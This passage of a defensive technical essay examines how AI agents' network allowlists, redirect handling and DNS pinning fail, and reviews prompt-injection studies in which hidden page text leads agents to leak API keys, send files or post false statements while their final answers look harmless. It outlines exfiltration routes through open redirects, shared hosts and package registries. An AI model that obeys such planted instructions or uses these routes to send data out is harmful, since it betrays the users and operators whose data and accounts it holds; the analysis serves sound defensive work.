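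Italy's Piracy Shield system blocks IP addresses and host names. APNIC's *An Italian case study* (2025) explains that providers have 30 minutes to block those reported, and mentions an unintended disruption of Google Drive. In June 2025 the system was blocking 10,918 IP addresses, and Prado reports for RIPE Labs that this fully blocked 6,712 other domains and partly blocked 402. That is far fewer than in Spain, although the studies used different methods, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

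### What an allowlist lets in

Sharing causes the opposite error on an allowlist. The neighbours get in, and because nothing breaks, the operator may never notice.

*Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) includes a list that shows how common this is. The paper tests coding agents under security restrictions, and its strictest setting allows only the 205 entries on that list. They are adapted from the default list for the web version of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Entries match as they do in the Codex proxy, so an entry without an asterisk covers a single host.

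Of the 205 entries in the list, 86 (42%) cover shared hosts, counted here as hosts that distribute code, files, container images or software packages published by outside account holders, or catalogues of them. The count includes alternative names for these hosts. It excludes companies' own downloads and documentation, sign-in pages, closed services, and broad wildcards where user content is secondary, such as `*.ubuntu.com`.

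| Content | Services, with number of entries | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Code repositories and related files | GitHub 12, GitLab 3, Bitbucket 3, Launchpad 3, SourceForge 2 | 23 |
| Container images (ready-made software environments) | Docker Hub 4, Google 2, GitHub 1, Amazon 1 | 8 |
| Cloud storage | Google 2, Amazon 1 | 3 |
| Software packages | npm and Yarn 6, Python 6, CPAN 5, RubyGems 4, Rust 4, Go 4, Maven Central 4, CocoaPods 3, NuGet 3, Packagist 3, Anaconda 2, Hex 2, packagecloud 2, pub.dev 2, Gradle plugins 1, Hackage 1 | 52 |

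The total would be lower without alternative names and higher with doubtful wildcards. Either way, the count excludes services that mainly receive data. The list has eight entries for Sentry, Datadog and Honeycomb, which collect logs and error reports from their customers' software. These services keep each customer's data in a separate account, so the host name alone doesn't show which customer will receive a report.

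Only 5 of the 86 entries are wildcards. The other 81 already name an exact host, so replacing every wildcard would still leave many shared hosts on the list. Most of the sharing is on paths or within the service itself.

The researchers' checks show how much content such a list can let through. The official solutions to 36 of their 89 test tasks needed the network, using 30 domains in total. Only 9 of those domains were on the list, and the researchers deliberately didn't add the other 21. Yet the network rule alone made only one task impossible, because the researchers could find an equivalent on a permitted host for everything else the solutions needed from blocked domains.

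Blocking a domain keeps the agent away from that domain's servers but not necessarily from its content, which may also be on permitted hosts. For example, the list doesn't include Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models, but the researchers obtained identical copies of one model's files from Amazon storage, which `*.amazonaws.com` permits, and of another's from GitHub. These were ordinary files, and popular developer resources are especially likely to have copies elsewhere. Still, an attacker who wants a copy on a permitted host can upload one.

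Attackers can also use these same hosts to extract private data. PromptArmor's *What domains should I add to my allowlist?* (2026) warns that anyone with a free account can publish to the npm package registry, and that an injected instruction could get an agent to publish private data there. It raises a similar concern about GitHub. `docs.google.com` also serves other people's forms, which can receive data through an ordinary fetch, so data could leak even if an operator allowed only read requests. PromptArmor, a security vendor, describes these as risks to assess and does not give figures for how often attackers use them.

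### Limiting access to the right tenant

If tenants have their own subdomains, an operator can solve the problem by listing the exact host. PromptArmor advises an operator who needs one service on Microsoft's Azure cloud to approve that service's full host name instead of `*.azure.com`, because any Azure customer, including an attacker, can set up a machine under a shared parent domain. Similarly, a rule for `*.amazonaws.com` matches storage that an attacker rents on Amazon's cloud as well as the operator's own.

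An exact host is safe only while the right tenant controls it, and control can change. In the Pennsylvania case, a domain on a provider's blocklist became available for registration, and the Center for Democracy & Technology, one of the groups that had sued, bought it and put up a site about the case. Such a change would be more dangerous on an allowlist. If an operator closes a cloud service but leaves its host on the list, and the cloud company lets another customer take the name, the agent will trust that customer. The operator should delete the entry before giving up the name.

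An exact-host rule can't separate tenants that share a host under different paths. They need a path rule or separate hosts. The rule also can't separate accounts on the same API host. PromptArmor describes in general terms how an operator can approve an API host for the agent's work when the host also accepts a key supplied by an attacker, so data can go to the attacker's account without leaving the approved host. The fix is to make sure that requests can use only the operator's credential.

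Cloudflare's *Dynamic, identity-aware, and secure Sandbox auth* (2026) describes running an agent in a sandbox and sending its requests through an outside proxy that runs the operator's own code. For requests to particular hosts, the proxy adds the right credential before forwarding them. The agent never has the credential, so it can't reveal it. The proxy can also choose a different key for each sandbox, so agents working for different users act under different accounts.

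A proxy that adds the right key to a request must also keep other keys out. In Cloudflare's example, the code sets a specific header, which replaces any value the agent put there. But some services also accept credentials in other headers, in the query or in the body. The proxy has to remove or refuse those too, or the service may still act on another party's key. A proxy that only relays encrypted traffic can't do this, because it can't read the request.

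Some services can also restrict which tenants an agent signs in to. The operator's proxy adds a header that names the permitted tenants, and the service blocks the agent from signing in to any other. Enforcing the limit at the service is convenient because the service can match each credential to its account. This works only if the agent can't bypass the proxy.

Cloudflare's storage example goes further. The proxy puts the sandbox's identifier in front of the name of each file the agent requests, so it always looks in that sandbox's part of the store. This is stronger than checking requests against a list of forbidden tenants, because the agent can't name another tenant's files through that route. Cloudflare is describing its own product, and its examples show how the control works but don't test it against attacks.

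Binding a request to the operator's account determines whose permissions the agent uses, but it doesn't stop the agent from reading a stranger's public repository or posting private data publicly under the operator's name. In GitLab's example of a token leaked through a review comment, the agent could have used the right account. The operator also needs to limit what that account can do, for example by giving it read access to one repository and no permission to post.

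Operators can also limit how long an agent can reach a shared host. Cloudflare suggests letting a sandbox download its software from npm and GitHub, then cutting off outside access before the agent continues. This suits package registries, which make up 52 of the 86 shared entries in the developer list, because many jobs need them only at the start. The downloads may still be harmful, but an agent that later reads a malicious instruction can't use the registry to send data out. If the agent keeps finding missing packages as it works, the operator would have to reopen the whole registry or supply the packages some other way.

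## Redirects and the final destination

Even a well-chosen allowlist entry controls only which host the agent contacts first. That host can respond with a redirect, which tells the agent's software to fetch a different address, and the software may do so without involving the model. Whether a domain rule still works then depends on which addresses the software checks and when.

### How a request moves to another host

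Most redirects are HTTP responses with a status code in the 300s and a `Location` header that contains the new address. The HTTP standard, published by the RFC Editor, permits a client to follow the redirect automatically but doesn't require it. After a 301, 302 or 303, clients normally fetch the new address with GET, even if the original request was a POST. After a 307 or 308, they keep the original method and send the body of a POST again. An agent that uploads a file to a permitted host could therefore send it to another host as well. Under the standard, clients need to take care when following such redirects automatically, because the user might not want the request repeated elsewhere.

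A redirect can also send credentials to another host. The standard recommends that a client remove the cookies and authorization headers it generated for the old address, but only that it consider removing those the calling program added. curl, a widely used download program, limits the credentials it sends to other hosts unless the user overrides this, according to the *Redirects* chapter of its guide. An agent tool that puts an API key in a custom header may have no such protection, so it should decide at each redirect which credentials to send.

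A page's content can also trigger a redirect, through an HTML tag or a script. A browser follows both kinds, but curl doesn't parse HTML, so it follows neither. A test with a simple fetching tool may therefore not show where a browser agent would end up.

Link shorteners redirect a short address on their own domain to a longer one, so their domain label gives no information about the destination. Checking a short link once isn't enough either, because the destination of a temporary redirect can change.

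An open redirect is a page that forwards visitors to any address supplied in the link. Sites build them to count outgoing clicks or to return people to where they were after signing in. If a permitted site has one, anybody can write a link that starts at that site and ends somewhere else. OpenAI gives this as one reason not to rely on lists of trusted sites. Similarly, when a permitted service fetches other pages on request, its domain label does not describe the content it returns.

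### One chain under three checks

Suppose an allowlist contains `portal.example` and `manual.example`. Hidden instructions have persuaded the agent to open a link that includes a customer's name, and the link leads through three addresses:

- `portal.example/leave`, an open redirect on a permitted site.
- `collector.example`, a stranger's server that isn't on the list. The portal copies its full address, including the customer's name, from the link.
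- `manual.example/setup`, a harmless page on a permitted site.

| Design | Hosts that receive a request | What the agent gets |
|---|---|---|
| Check only the first address | portal, collector, manual | the manual |
| Check only the last address | portal, collector, manual | the manual |
| Check every address before connecting | portal | a refusal |

A tool that checks only the first address approves the portal and follows the redirects without checking the rest, while one that checks only the last address follows the whole chain before finding that `manual.example` is on the list. In both cases the stranger gets the customer's name, and nothing looks wrong because the agent has the manual it asked for.

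Now suppose that `collector.example` forwards to a harmful page on another unlisted host. If the tool checks only the first address in the chain, the agent reads that page. If it checks only the last, it can discard the page before the model reads it, which prevents the injection but not a leak. A server has to receive a URL before it can respond, so any private data in the URL has already reached the server when the tool checks the response.

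Checking every address before connecting stops both versions of the chain at `collector.example`. To do this, the tool has to turn off automatic redirects in its HTTP library, read each `Location` header itself, and apply the rule before it makes the next request. Docs.rs' *koda-core 0.3.2* documents a small open-source agent that works this way. According to a comment in its code, the library would otherwise follow redirects silently, without repeating the check. A browser agent also has to apply the rule when a tag or script on the page sends the browser to another address.

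A network proxy does much of this automatically, because contacting a new host requires a new connection and the proxy checks each one against its list. The check fails if another company's machine fetches the page. For instance, the open-source agent OpenClaw can retry a page through an outside provider when it can't extract the content itself. If the provider follows a redirect on its own servers, the operator's proxy cannot block it.

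Hop-by-hop checking is also no more precise than the rule it applies. If the stranger's page were on a permitted shared host, every address in the chain would pass. If `collector.example` were a harmless click counter, the check would stop the agent from opening a manual it was allowed to read.

### When a name leads to a different machine

DNS rebinding, which OpenAI warns Codex users about, works when a tool looks up a host name twice, first to check the IP address and then to connect. The name's owner changes the address between the two lookups. OWASP's *A10:2021* (2021), guidance from a software security non-profit, links it to a wider class of "time of check, time of use" faults, in which something changes between the approval and the action.

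The remedy, called DNS pinning, is to look up the host name once, check the resulting IP address, and connect to that same address. The tool still sends the server the original host name. It has to repeat the procedure at every redirect, since each new host name needs its own lookup. HTTPS, unlike plain HTTP, gives some protection even without pinning, because an internal machine normally has no valid certificate for the attacker's host name.

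GitLab's *GHSA-8mvx-p2r9-r375* (2026) reports that OpenClaw used pinning but could lose it when the machine's settings specified a proxy. The guard looked up the name and checked the destination, but the connection could then go through the proxy, which wasn't bound to the approved IP address. The program that decides where the connection goes should therefore do the check. OSV's entry for the same flaw, also titled *GHSA-8mvx-p2r9-r375*, lists 2026.3.2 as the first fixed version, which keeps pinning for untrusted URLs. Operators can still let a proxy look up names, but OpenClaw's *Web fetch* recommends this only if they control the proxy and it enforces their policy after the lookup.

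Even with pinning, the tool has to refuse internal addresses, because an attacker's host name could point to an internal machine from the start, and pinning would then connect the agent to it. The agent's requests come from inside the operator's network, so they can reach services that the firewall hides from outsiders, some of which may accept any request from inside without further checks. OWASP's examples include the metadata service that most cloud providers offer to their customers' machines, from which an attacker can read sensitive information.

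*Server Side Request Forgery (SSRF)*, a page on the developer reference site MDN, describes an outside domain that only redirects to the local machine, which defeats a check that covers only the first address. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (2026) recommends blocking loopback addresses (which a machine uses to contact itself), private and link-local ranges, internal host names, cloud metadata services and administrative services, unless the agent clearly needs them.

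A name on the allowlist shouldn't override this refusal. In Codex, an operator who wants to permit one local destination has to list its exact IP address or `localhost`, because a wildcard doesn't count as an exception. Docker's default policy permits any destination it doesn't explicitly block, but the proxy checks the IP address behind the name against a set of blocked ranges, so it also catches other names for the local machine.

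Writing out the internal ranges by hand is error-prone. OSV's *OpenClaw has incomplete IPv4 special-use SSRF blocking in web fetch guard* describes a check that missed several ranges in OpenClaw versions up to 2026.2.21-2. OWASP advises against relying on lists of forbidden destinations for this purpose. A tool could instead accept only addresses it recognises as public, so a range the programmer forgot would be wrongly blocked rather than wrongly allowed.

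Before version 2026.3.1, OpenClaw also followed links cited by its search tool under a policy that allowed access to private networks, according to Rapid7's *CVE-2026-31989*. Anyone who could influence where a citation redirected could therefore trigger requests to internal machines. The three OpenClaw flaws came from an incomplete list, a lenient policy in one tool, and a connection that bypassed the pinned address. An operator who tests only the ordinary fetching tool could easily miss the last two. Sending every tool's requests through the same checking code would make such gaps less likely.

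### How current tools handle redirects

Fetching tools differ in how they handle redirects. When a redirect leads to a different host, Claude Code's WebFetch tool treats it as a new request, while OpenClaw's tool checks the new host and continues automatically. Coding agents also often run curl from the command line, where curl's own defaults apply.

| Tool | Redirect within the host | Redirect to another host | Maximum number followed |
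|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's WebFetch | follows it | returns the new address to the agent | not stated |
| OpenClaw's web fetch | checks it, then follows | checks it, then follows | 3 by default |
| curl, by default | does not follow | does not follow | none |
| curl, with following turned on | follows it | follows it, with limits on credentials | 30 by default |

Anthropic explains in its reference for Claude Code that when a URL redirects to another host, the WebFetch tool returns a short text with the original URL and the new one. The model then has to call the tool again. *Inside Claude Code's Web Tools* (2025), an independent developer's account of how the program behaves as it runs, reports that WebFetch automatically follows redirects within the same host.

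Following redirects within one host is convenient and usually safe under a domain rule, since the same rule applies to every page on the host. It's less safe on a shared host, where a redirect from `pages.sitehost.example/ours/` to `pages.sitehost.example/stranger/` moves the agent from one tenant to another without changing the host. An operator with path rules has to check redirects within the host as well.

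Returning the new address to the agent lets the ordinary permission rules apply to it. Those rules provide the safety. The model's decision to make the second call adds little, because a model that is following a hidden instruction will probably follow the redirect too. The server also chooses the text of the new address, so returning it adds untrusted text to the model's context.

In Claude Code's Manual and acceptEdits modes, WebFetch asks the user before fetching from a domain, unless a rule already covers the domain or the domain is in a built-in set of documentation sites. In auto and bypassPermissions modes, it asks only if a user's rule requires it. A cross-host redirect may therefore lead to a question in one session and not in another, even though the tool handles the redirect the same way in both. A separate domain safety check applies whatever the user's rules allow, although a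 setting can turn it off.

A user can approve one fetch or tell Claude Code not to ask again for that domain. Choosing not to be asked again saves an allow rule for the whole domain in that code repository. The rule also applies to Claude Code's sandbox, so commands that run there can reach the domain too. Someone who only wanted the agent to read the page at the end of a redirect may therefore give its commands a place to send data. Adding a domain to the sandbox's allowlist does not remove WebFetch's approval prompt.

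OpenClaw's design needs fewer model calls and no questions to the user. Its fetching tool limits redirects to three by default and blocks private and internal hosts. Those checks protect the operator's internal machines, but they wouldn't by themselves stop a redirect to a stranger's public server. To prevent leaks, the operator would also have to restrict public destinations, for example with a proxy and an allowlist.

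A rule in one tool also doesn't apply to other tools. WebFetch refuses `localhost` and any host name without a dot, but the error message contains instructions for Claude to reach local servers with curl on the command line. This is reasonable for a developer testing a website on the same machine, but an operator who wants to keep the agent away from local services has to restrict its commands separately.

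### Sign-ins and downloads

OWASP advises web developers to disable redirects altogether. MDN instead recommends that software validate each new address, limit the length of the chain, and not follow redirects automatically. MDN's approach suits agents better, because an agent that never followed a redirect would fail on many ordinary sites.

Signing in with another company's account usually takes the browser to that company's host and back. Downloads often start on a project's website and end at a storage service. A strict hop-by-hop check wrongly blocks these requests whenever one of the hosts is missing from the allowlist. If the tool instead asks a person about each unfamiliar host, one sign-in may lead to several questions.

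If thousands of customers share the missing host, permitting it can be worse than the false block. A narrower option is to permit the storage host only when the permitted download site has just redirected the agent there. The agent then can't open an address on the storage host directly. This still depends on the download site having no open redirect, and the tool has to record how it reached each address.

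For software packages, the tool can also compare the downloaded file with a fingerprint the operator recorded earlier. If they match, it matters much less which host supplied the file. This check does not stop the requests from carrying data out.

Sign-in and download addresses often contain a temporary code that grants access, so handing these redirects back to the model puts the code in its context and perhaps its logs. It is safer to let ordinary software complete the sign-in, using a fixed list of the hosts involved, and then give the agent the signed-in session.

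### The *Silent Egress* experiment

Network rules matter most once an agent has accepted someone else's instructions. Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *Silent Egress*, tested this in a closed setup at eBay. They used Qwen2.5, an openly available language model, with 7 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Each time, they asked it to summarise a page. The software loaded the page and put its text in the model's context, next to private data such as an API key. Hidden instructions in the page told the model to send that data to the researchers' server.

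The researchers placed the instructions in the title, description, body or link text. The agent reached the page either directly or through a chain of up to three redirects. The instructions were to send the data either whole or in four pieces. The researchers ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times, for a total of 480 runs.

The agent sent an unwanted request in 423 runs, or 88.1% (the abstract gives about 0.89). In 95% of those runs, the final answer to the user looked harmless. The agent sent no unwanted requests in 120 control runs with ordinary pages, so the hidden instructions were the cause.

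Redirects made almost no difference to the attack, which succeeded in 210 of 240 runs with direct delivery and 213 of 240 with redirects. This is expected, because nothing in these runs checked the addresses.

Splitting the data made the attack less reliable. At least one request got out in 185 of 240 runs, compared with 238 of 240 when the agent sent the data whole. The paper also reports that splitting reduced the share of runs in which sensitive data appeared in the first request from 97% to 26%. That measure is doubtful because the figure for the first three requests together is only 16%, and by the paper's own definition it can't be lower than the figure for the first request alone.

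The 88% comes from a test that Lan and colleagues deliberately set up to favour the attacker, so it doesn't estimate how often agents leak data in practice. They placed the secret in the model's context, gave the model few instructions of its own, and spelled out how to call the web tool. Testing one small model under these conditions can show that the attack works and that a reviewer who reads only the final answer will usually miss it, but not how often a larger model with better safeguards would comply. The researchers argue that more capable models might be more vulnerable because they follow instructions more reliably, but they tested none and acknowledge that such models may also resist some attacks.

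They then compared defences, with 30 runs for each. These runs all used direct delivery, instructions in the page body, and data sent whole.

| Defence | Runs with an attempt to send | Runs in which a request got out |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 30 |
| Warning in the model's instructions | 20 | 20 |
| Tags that mark page text as untrusted | 30 | 30 |
| Warning and tags | 17 | 17 |
| Domain allowlist | 30 | 0 |
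| "Redirect detection" | 25 | 0 |
| Filter for words such as "password" | 7 | 0 |
| Filter for random-looking values | 0 | 0 |
| All of these | 0 | 0 |

In the allowlist test, the model tried to send the data every time, and the software blocked every attempt. But the researchers chose a collection domain that was plainly outside the list, so a correctly working allowlist could hardly have let the data through. The test confirms that a rule enforced outside the model still holds after the model has failed, but it didn't measure how often an attacker could find a route through a permitted host.

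"Redirect detection" is a misleading name for the filter the researchers tested, which blocked bare IP addresses, certain domain endings such as `.xyz`, and paths containing words such as "collect" or "steal". It didn't follow redirect chains, and these runs contained none. The paper's example of a collection address has "collect" in its path, so an attacker might have avoided the filter by choosing another word. The abstract recommends redirect-chain analysis as one of the more effective controls, which is sensible advice, but the experiment provides no evidence for it.

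The results for the two content filters are harder to explain. They act on requests that the model has already written, so they shouldn't reduce the number of attempts. The paper suggests that the model sometimes disguised the secret and so didn't trigger the word filter, but then some disguised requests should have got out, and none did. With only 30 runs, zero is also compatible with a true rate of almost 10%.

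Lan and colleagues say an attacker could bypass an allowlist through an open redirect on a trusted site, a compromised site, or an abandoned subdomain that the attacker takes over, but they tested none of these. A useful next experiment would be to put an open redirect on a permitted host and compare an allowlist that checks only the first address with one that checks every hop.

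## Risk that sits on individual pages

A tool that checks every redirect can ensure the agent ends up on a permitted host, but the page it opens there may still be harmful. Page-level risk belongs to one page, or one function of a page, rather than to the whole domain. It can exist even on a site run by a single organisation.

A page can be dangerous because of the content the agent reads there, which may come from the site's users, an intruder, an advertiser or a later edit. It can also be dangerous because it lets the agent take actions such as transferring money.

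### Text that users write

Suppose a reputable shop's product page for a kettle has the shop's description and 200 customer reviews, one of which contains instructions for AI agents. The domain label, "shopping", is correct. The URL is the same as before the review appeared, and a path rule can't separate the review from the description because both are on one page. The operator could block every page with reviews, but then the agent couldn't help someone who wants to know whether the kettle lasts. The risk is visible only in the text itself or in an odd action the agent takes after reading it.

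The URL helps a little more on sites that give users' contributions their own pages. A code repository usually has separate addresses for its documentation and its issues, so an agent can tell from the path that strangers may have written a page, but not whether the page is hostile. Many wikis also give each past version of an article its own address. An agent could use one to read a version that somebody has already reviewed, but it would miss any later corrections.

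Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Web*, tested hostile comments on four browser agents: OpenAI's Operator, Browser Use, OpenOperator and Do Browser. They built a website called City-Explorer, which described European cities and let visitors post comments. They posted hostile comments there, some as text and some as images, and then gave the agents ordinary tasks such as summarising the page. Most of the comments were disguised as notes to help the agent do its task better and did not order it to abandon the task.

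The table lists the eight attacks the paper demonstrates. The last column is an inference from how domain rules work, because Shapira and colleagues did not test an allowlist.

| Agent | What it did | Would an allowlist with only City-Explorer have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|
| Do Browser | Joined a video meeting with the camera and microphone on | yes |
| Do Browser | Sent a saved Facebook password to an outside server | yes |
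| Do Browser | Posted a false confession on Twitter | yes |
| Browser Use | Sent a file from the user's computer to an outside server | yes |
| OpenAI Operator | Left for a BBC page | yes |
| OpenAI Operator | Posted an embarrassing comment on City-Explorer as the user | no |
| OpenAI Operator | Summarised New York City instead of the page | no |
| OpenOperator | Reloaded the page until it crashed | no |

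A strict allowlist would have done well here, even though it couldn't have identified the hostile comment. But it would not have stopped the three attacks that stayed on City-Explorer. If the user's other work required Google Meet and Twitter, the operator would have allowed those sites too, and the video meeting and false confession attacks would also have got through.

The paper's success rates of 80% to 100% come from a separate experiment with Browser Use, so they don't describe all four agents. The researchers ran Browser Use with several language models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and made 20 attempts for each combination of model and attack. Attacks meant to stop the agent from working or send it to another site succeeded 90% to 100% of the time, and those meant to steal files or post on social media succeeded 80% to 100% of the time. With 20 attempts, a result of 80% is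 compatible with a true rate from about 56% to 94%. The researchers also sometimes reworded a comment to suit a particular model, as a determined attacker would, so the rates don't show how well one fixed text works across models.

These results are for agents and models available in June 2025. OpenAI's Operator already had some protection. It was much less likely to post a comment without asking, unless the user had told it to handle the whole task alone.

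### Compromised pages and embedded material

An intruder who steals a university web editor's password could add hidden text to one existing events page. The university's domain has a long, clean record and the page's URL stays the same, so only the content or the agent's next action reveals the risk. The intruder's text looks like the university's own, whereas a shop's page may mark where the customer reviews begin. An intruder who creates new pages instead may leave odd paths that a URL check could catch.

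If somebody reports the intrusion, a labelling service might eventually mark the university's whole domain as malicious. This would block thousands of harmless pages, perhaps long after the university had repaired the bad one.

Other hostile material comes from outside the site. A newspaper article may contain a frame, which displays a separate document inside the page, and an advertising company may choose the ad for that frame each time the page loads. Two agents that open the same article can therefore get different ads, one harmless and one with hidden instructions. Neither the newspaper's label nor the article's URL indicates which ad an agent will get.

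The browser fetches the frame with a separate request, however, so a domain rule can block the advertising host and still allow the article. An agent seldom needs the ads, so it loses little when they are blocked. The rule fails if the newspaper serves ads from its own host, or if the advertising company serves them from a host the agent needs for something else. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, describes a design for Google's browser in which the model doesn't receive frames from origins unrelated to its task.

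Advertising companies can also reject bad ads before they reach any newspaper, but attackers have started to target AI systems that do this work. *Fooling AI Agents* (2026), from the security company Palo Alto Networks' research group, Unit 42, describes a page with a scam ad for "military glasses" that contained 24 hidden attempts to make an AI reviewer approve the ad. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case of such an attack working against a review system in real use.

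### Pages that change or differ between visitors

A software project's installation guide may be harmless when a labelling service visits in March and contain hostile instructions by June. A server can also send a clean page to the labelling service and a hostile one to the agent, which is called cloaking. The domain and URL are the same in both cases, so only the content the agent itself receives on that visit reveals the risk.

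In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) provide some evidence of how quickly labels could go out of date. In October 2025 data from Common Crawl, a public collection of web pages, they found 9,676 pages with instructions aimed at AI systems. They then looked for older copies of these pages in the Internet Archive.

| Time before October 2025 | Pages with an archived copy | Copies without the instructions |
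|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 9,236 | 636 (7%) |
| 6 months | 8,896 | 2,019 (23%) |
| 12 months | 8,620 | 2,948 (34%) |

Even a perfect check a year earlier would have missed about a third of these pages. The researchers looked up only pages that had instructions in October 2025, so it doesn't follow that a third of clean pages turn bad within a year.

A judgment that a page is risky can become outdated too. When Khodayari and colleagues revisited pages in January 2026, 1,583 of the 4,608 instructions they had found in HTML elements were gone, often because a listing had expired or somebody had changed the page. Some sites might have shown the automated browser a different version, so the researchers also checked the pages by hand in an ordinary browser window. Their method still can't detect a site that shows its instructions only to particular AI agents.

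### A bank's help page and its transfer page

A page can be risky without containing hostile text. Suppose a bank explains how to send money at `bank.example/help/transfers` and lets customers send it at `bank.example/transfers/new`. The domain label correctly identifies the site as banking but doesn't distinguish between the two pages. Their URLs do, but they wouldn't if the bank ran everything from a single address and changed only what appeared on the screen. The risk would then show only in the action, such as pressing the button that confirms a payment.

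Google's Chrome combines a domain-level check with checks on actions. In December 2025, Parker said that Chrome's agent needs the user's confirmation before it opens certain sensitive sites, such as those for bank transactions or personal medical information. Ordinary code checks sites against a fixed list. Chrome also asks before it signs in with a saved password, and the agent tries to pause before purchases, payments, messages and other consequential actions.

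The table shows how these checks apply to five invented requests. In these examples, the list covers the bank's whole site but not the shop or the webmail service.

| What the agent is about to do | Does the site list trigger a question? | Does another check trigger one? |
|---|---|---|
| Read the bank's opening hours | yes, needlessly | no |
| Read the user's bank balance | yes | yes, if Chrome has to sign in with a saved password |
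| Transfer money | yes | yes, before the payment |
| Buy a kettle from a small shop | no | yes, before the purchase |
| Read a medical test result in webmail | no | no, if the user is already signed in |

The list overflags because most of what a bank publishes is harmless to read. If an agent visited the bank 20 times and only 3 visits involved an account, 17 of its questions to the user would be needless. Those 17 could make the user more likely to approve the other 3 without reading them, which is the habituation that NVIDIA warns about. Parker gives no figures for needless questions. A bank could reduce the number of needless questions by putting its public pages on a separate host, if the list named exact hosts.

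For transfers, the site list is mainly a backup in case the agent doesn't recognise a payment. It is more useful for protecting the bank balance, because if the user is already signed in, the agent can read the balance without buying, sending or submitting anything, and so may not trigger any of the other checks. But a list of sites can't cover private information that turns up on general-purpose services, as in the webmail example.

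### How many public pages contain instructions for agents

To measure how common these instructions are, Khodayari and colleagues searched about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 collection, or 1.2 billion URLs on 24.8 million hosts. They looked for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection and found 27,860 matches. Many were in tutorials, source code or news about the subject, so two reviewers sorted the matches by context, applying rules to groups of similar cases and reading the unresolved ones individually. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts, or about 1 page in 124,000 and 1 host in 87,000.

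The researchers also worked out who had put each instruction there.

| Who added the text | Injections | Pages | Hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site operators | 9,731 | 7,491 | 179 |
| Contributors, for example in job advertisements | 2,124 | 2,058 | 25 |
| Users, for example in comments | 220 | 127 | 81 |
| Total | 12,075 | 9,676 | 285 |

A domain rule could handle many of the operators' injections reasonably well, because an operator may put the same text on every page. Text from contributors and users is more often a page-level problem. It accounts for 23% of the pages but 37% of the hosts. Comments are a tiny share of the total, but they are spread over 81 hosts with fewer than two affected pages each, so blocking those hosts would mostly block harmless pages. No category covers hacked pages, which the researchers would probably have counted as the operator's own.

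No one has counted how many injections are on otherwise reputable domains. Khodayari and colleagues compared injection rates by popularity, which is only a rough substitute for reputation. Rates were lower among the 10,000 most popular domains and rose sharply beyond the 100,000th, but they were elevated even on some popular domains for job listings, shopping, web hosting and phone services. The researchers withheld the addresses to avoid singling out site owners. Other researchers can apply for the full data, and comparing it with a reputation list would be useful.

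Most of the instructions also had purposes other than attacking the agent's user. The researchers sorted a larger set of 15,387 injections by purpose, including 3,312 from Censys and Shodan, two search services for internet-connected machines. An injection could have several purposes. The largest group, with 8,894 injections, was meant to disrupt AI systems, for example by making them produce nonsense. There were 4,093 meant to protect content or personal information from reuse, 3,096 meant to expose automated visitors, and 13 meant to steal data.

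Many agents would never see some of these instructions. Of the 12,075 injections from Common Crawl, 5,408 were operators' instructions in HTTP headers, which a server sends along with the page. If the browsing tool passes only the page's text to the model, the headers don't reach it.

Google reported a similar search in April 2026. It searched several monthly Common Crawl collections, each with 2 to 3 billion pages, for common phrases. Its Gemini model classified the matches, and then people reviewed the results. Google found mostly pranks, attempts to promote a business, guidance for AI summaries and attempts to keep agents away. It also found a few attempts to steal data and some to delete files, but little sophistication. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google published no counts, so that could mean a few dozen more pages or several thousand.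 The search also missed most social media, where strangers write nearly all the content, because Common Crawl leaves it out.

Unit 42 examined attacks in its company's security data, including attempts to make agents buy a subscription or delete a database, and attributes them to malicious websites. A domain label can work well against a site that exists only to deceive, once someone has identified it. So these cases show that people try serious attacks, but they are weak evidence about hostile text on good sites.

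### Why crude instructions rarely work

After finding the instructions, Khodayari and colleagues tested whether models followed them. They chose 100 different instructions and asked 13 models to summarise the pages that contained them. Each model received each page in four forms, for a total of 5,200 runs.

| Form of the page | Runs in which the model followed the instruction | Runs that ended in an error |
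|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Snapshot of the page as the browser displays it | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| HTML | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Full server response, including headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Models followed the injected instructions most often when pages were given as plain text, probably because that format removes the signs that an instruction was invisible to human readers. The low rates for HTML and full responses are partly misleading, since many of those pages were too long for the model to process. The two closed models, GPT-5.4 and Seed 2.0 Mini, followed the instructions in only 5 of 800 runs. In six runs across the whole test, a model recognised the injection but still followed it.

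These rates are far below the 80% to 100% in *Mind the Web*. The models were newer, but the instructions were also much cruder. Most were written for any AI that read the page, while *Mind the Web* used instructions written for a particular task and revised when they failed. The success measures also differ, because a model that only writes a summary can't send a file or post a comment.

A web-wide search is most likely to miss the kind of text that worked for Shapira and colleagues. Both searches relied on familiar phrases, such as commands to ignore earlier instructions. *Mind the Web* instead used text that looked like help with the task. Khodayari and colleagues describe their count as a lower bound, and the undercount could be greatest for the most dangerous pages.

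### Prevalence and exposure

Prevalence is the share of pages that contain hostile text, and exposure is the share of an agent's visits that go to those pages. The two would be equal if agents opened pages at random. At the rate Khodayari and colleagues found, an agent that opened 1,000 random pages would have about a 0.8% chance of encountering at least one injection of any kind.

But agents follow search results and links in messages, so an attacker can steer them to a hostile page. One such page that ranks highly for a common question can receive more visits than a million obscure pages. Shapira and colleagues likewise assume that an attacker would comment on busy pages or buy ads aimed at a particular bank's customers.

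A lower injection rate on popular domains therefore doesn't necessarily mean that agents encounter fewer injections there. If injected pages are a tenth as common on popular sites but agents visit those sites fifty times as often, agents will encounter five times as many injections on the popular sites, assuming visits are spread evenly across the pages in each group. The tenth and the fifty are invented, because nobody has published a measurement of how often agents in ordinary use open injected pages.

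Some agents meet hostile text because of the work they do. Khodayari and colleagues found only 48 injections that promoted a job candidate, on 40 pages, among 1.2 billion URLs from Common Crawl, which doesn't include applications sent privately. But a recruiter's agent has to open every application it receives, so it will read any such text that an applicant includes.

An operator can estimate its agents' exposure to hostile text better from a log of the pages they have opened than from a count across the whole web. Checking a random sample of those visits would show how often the agents have encountered such text so far. The log would need to include the content as the agent received it, since the live page may have changed since the visit.

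## Rules on the path and the request method

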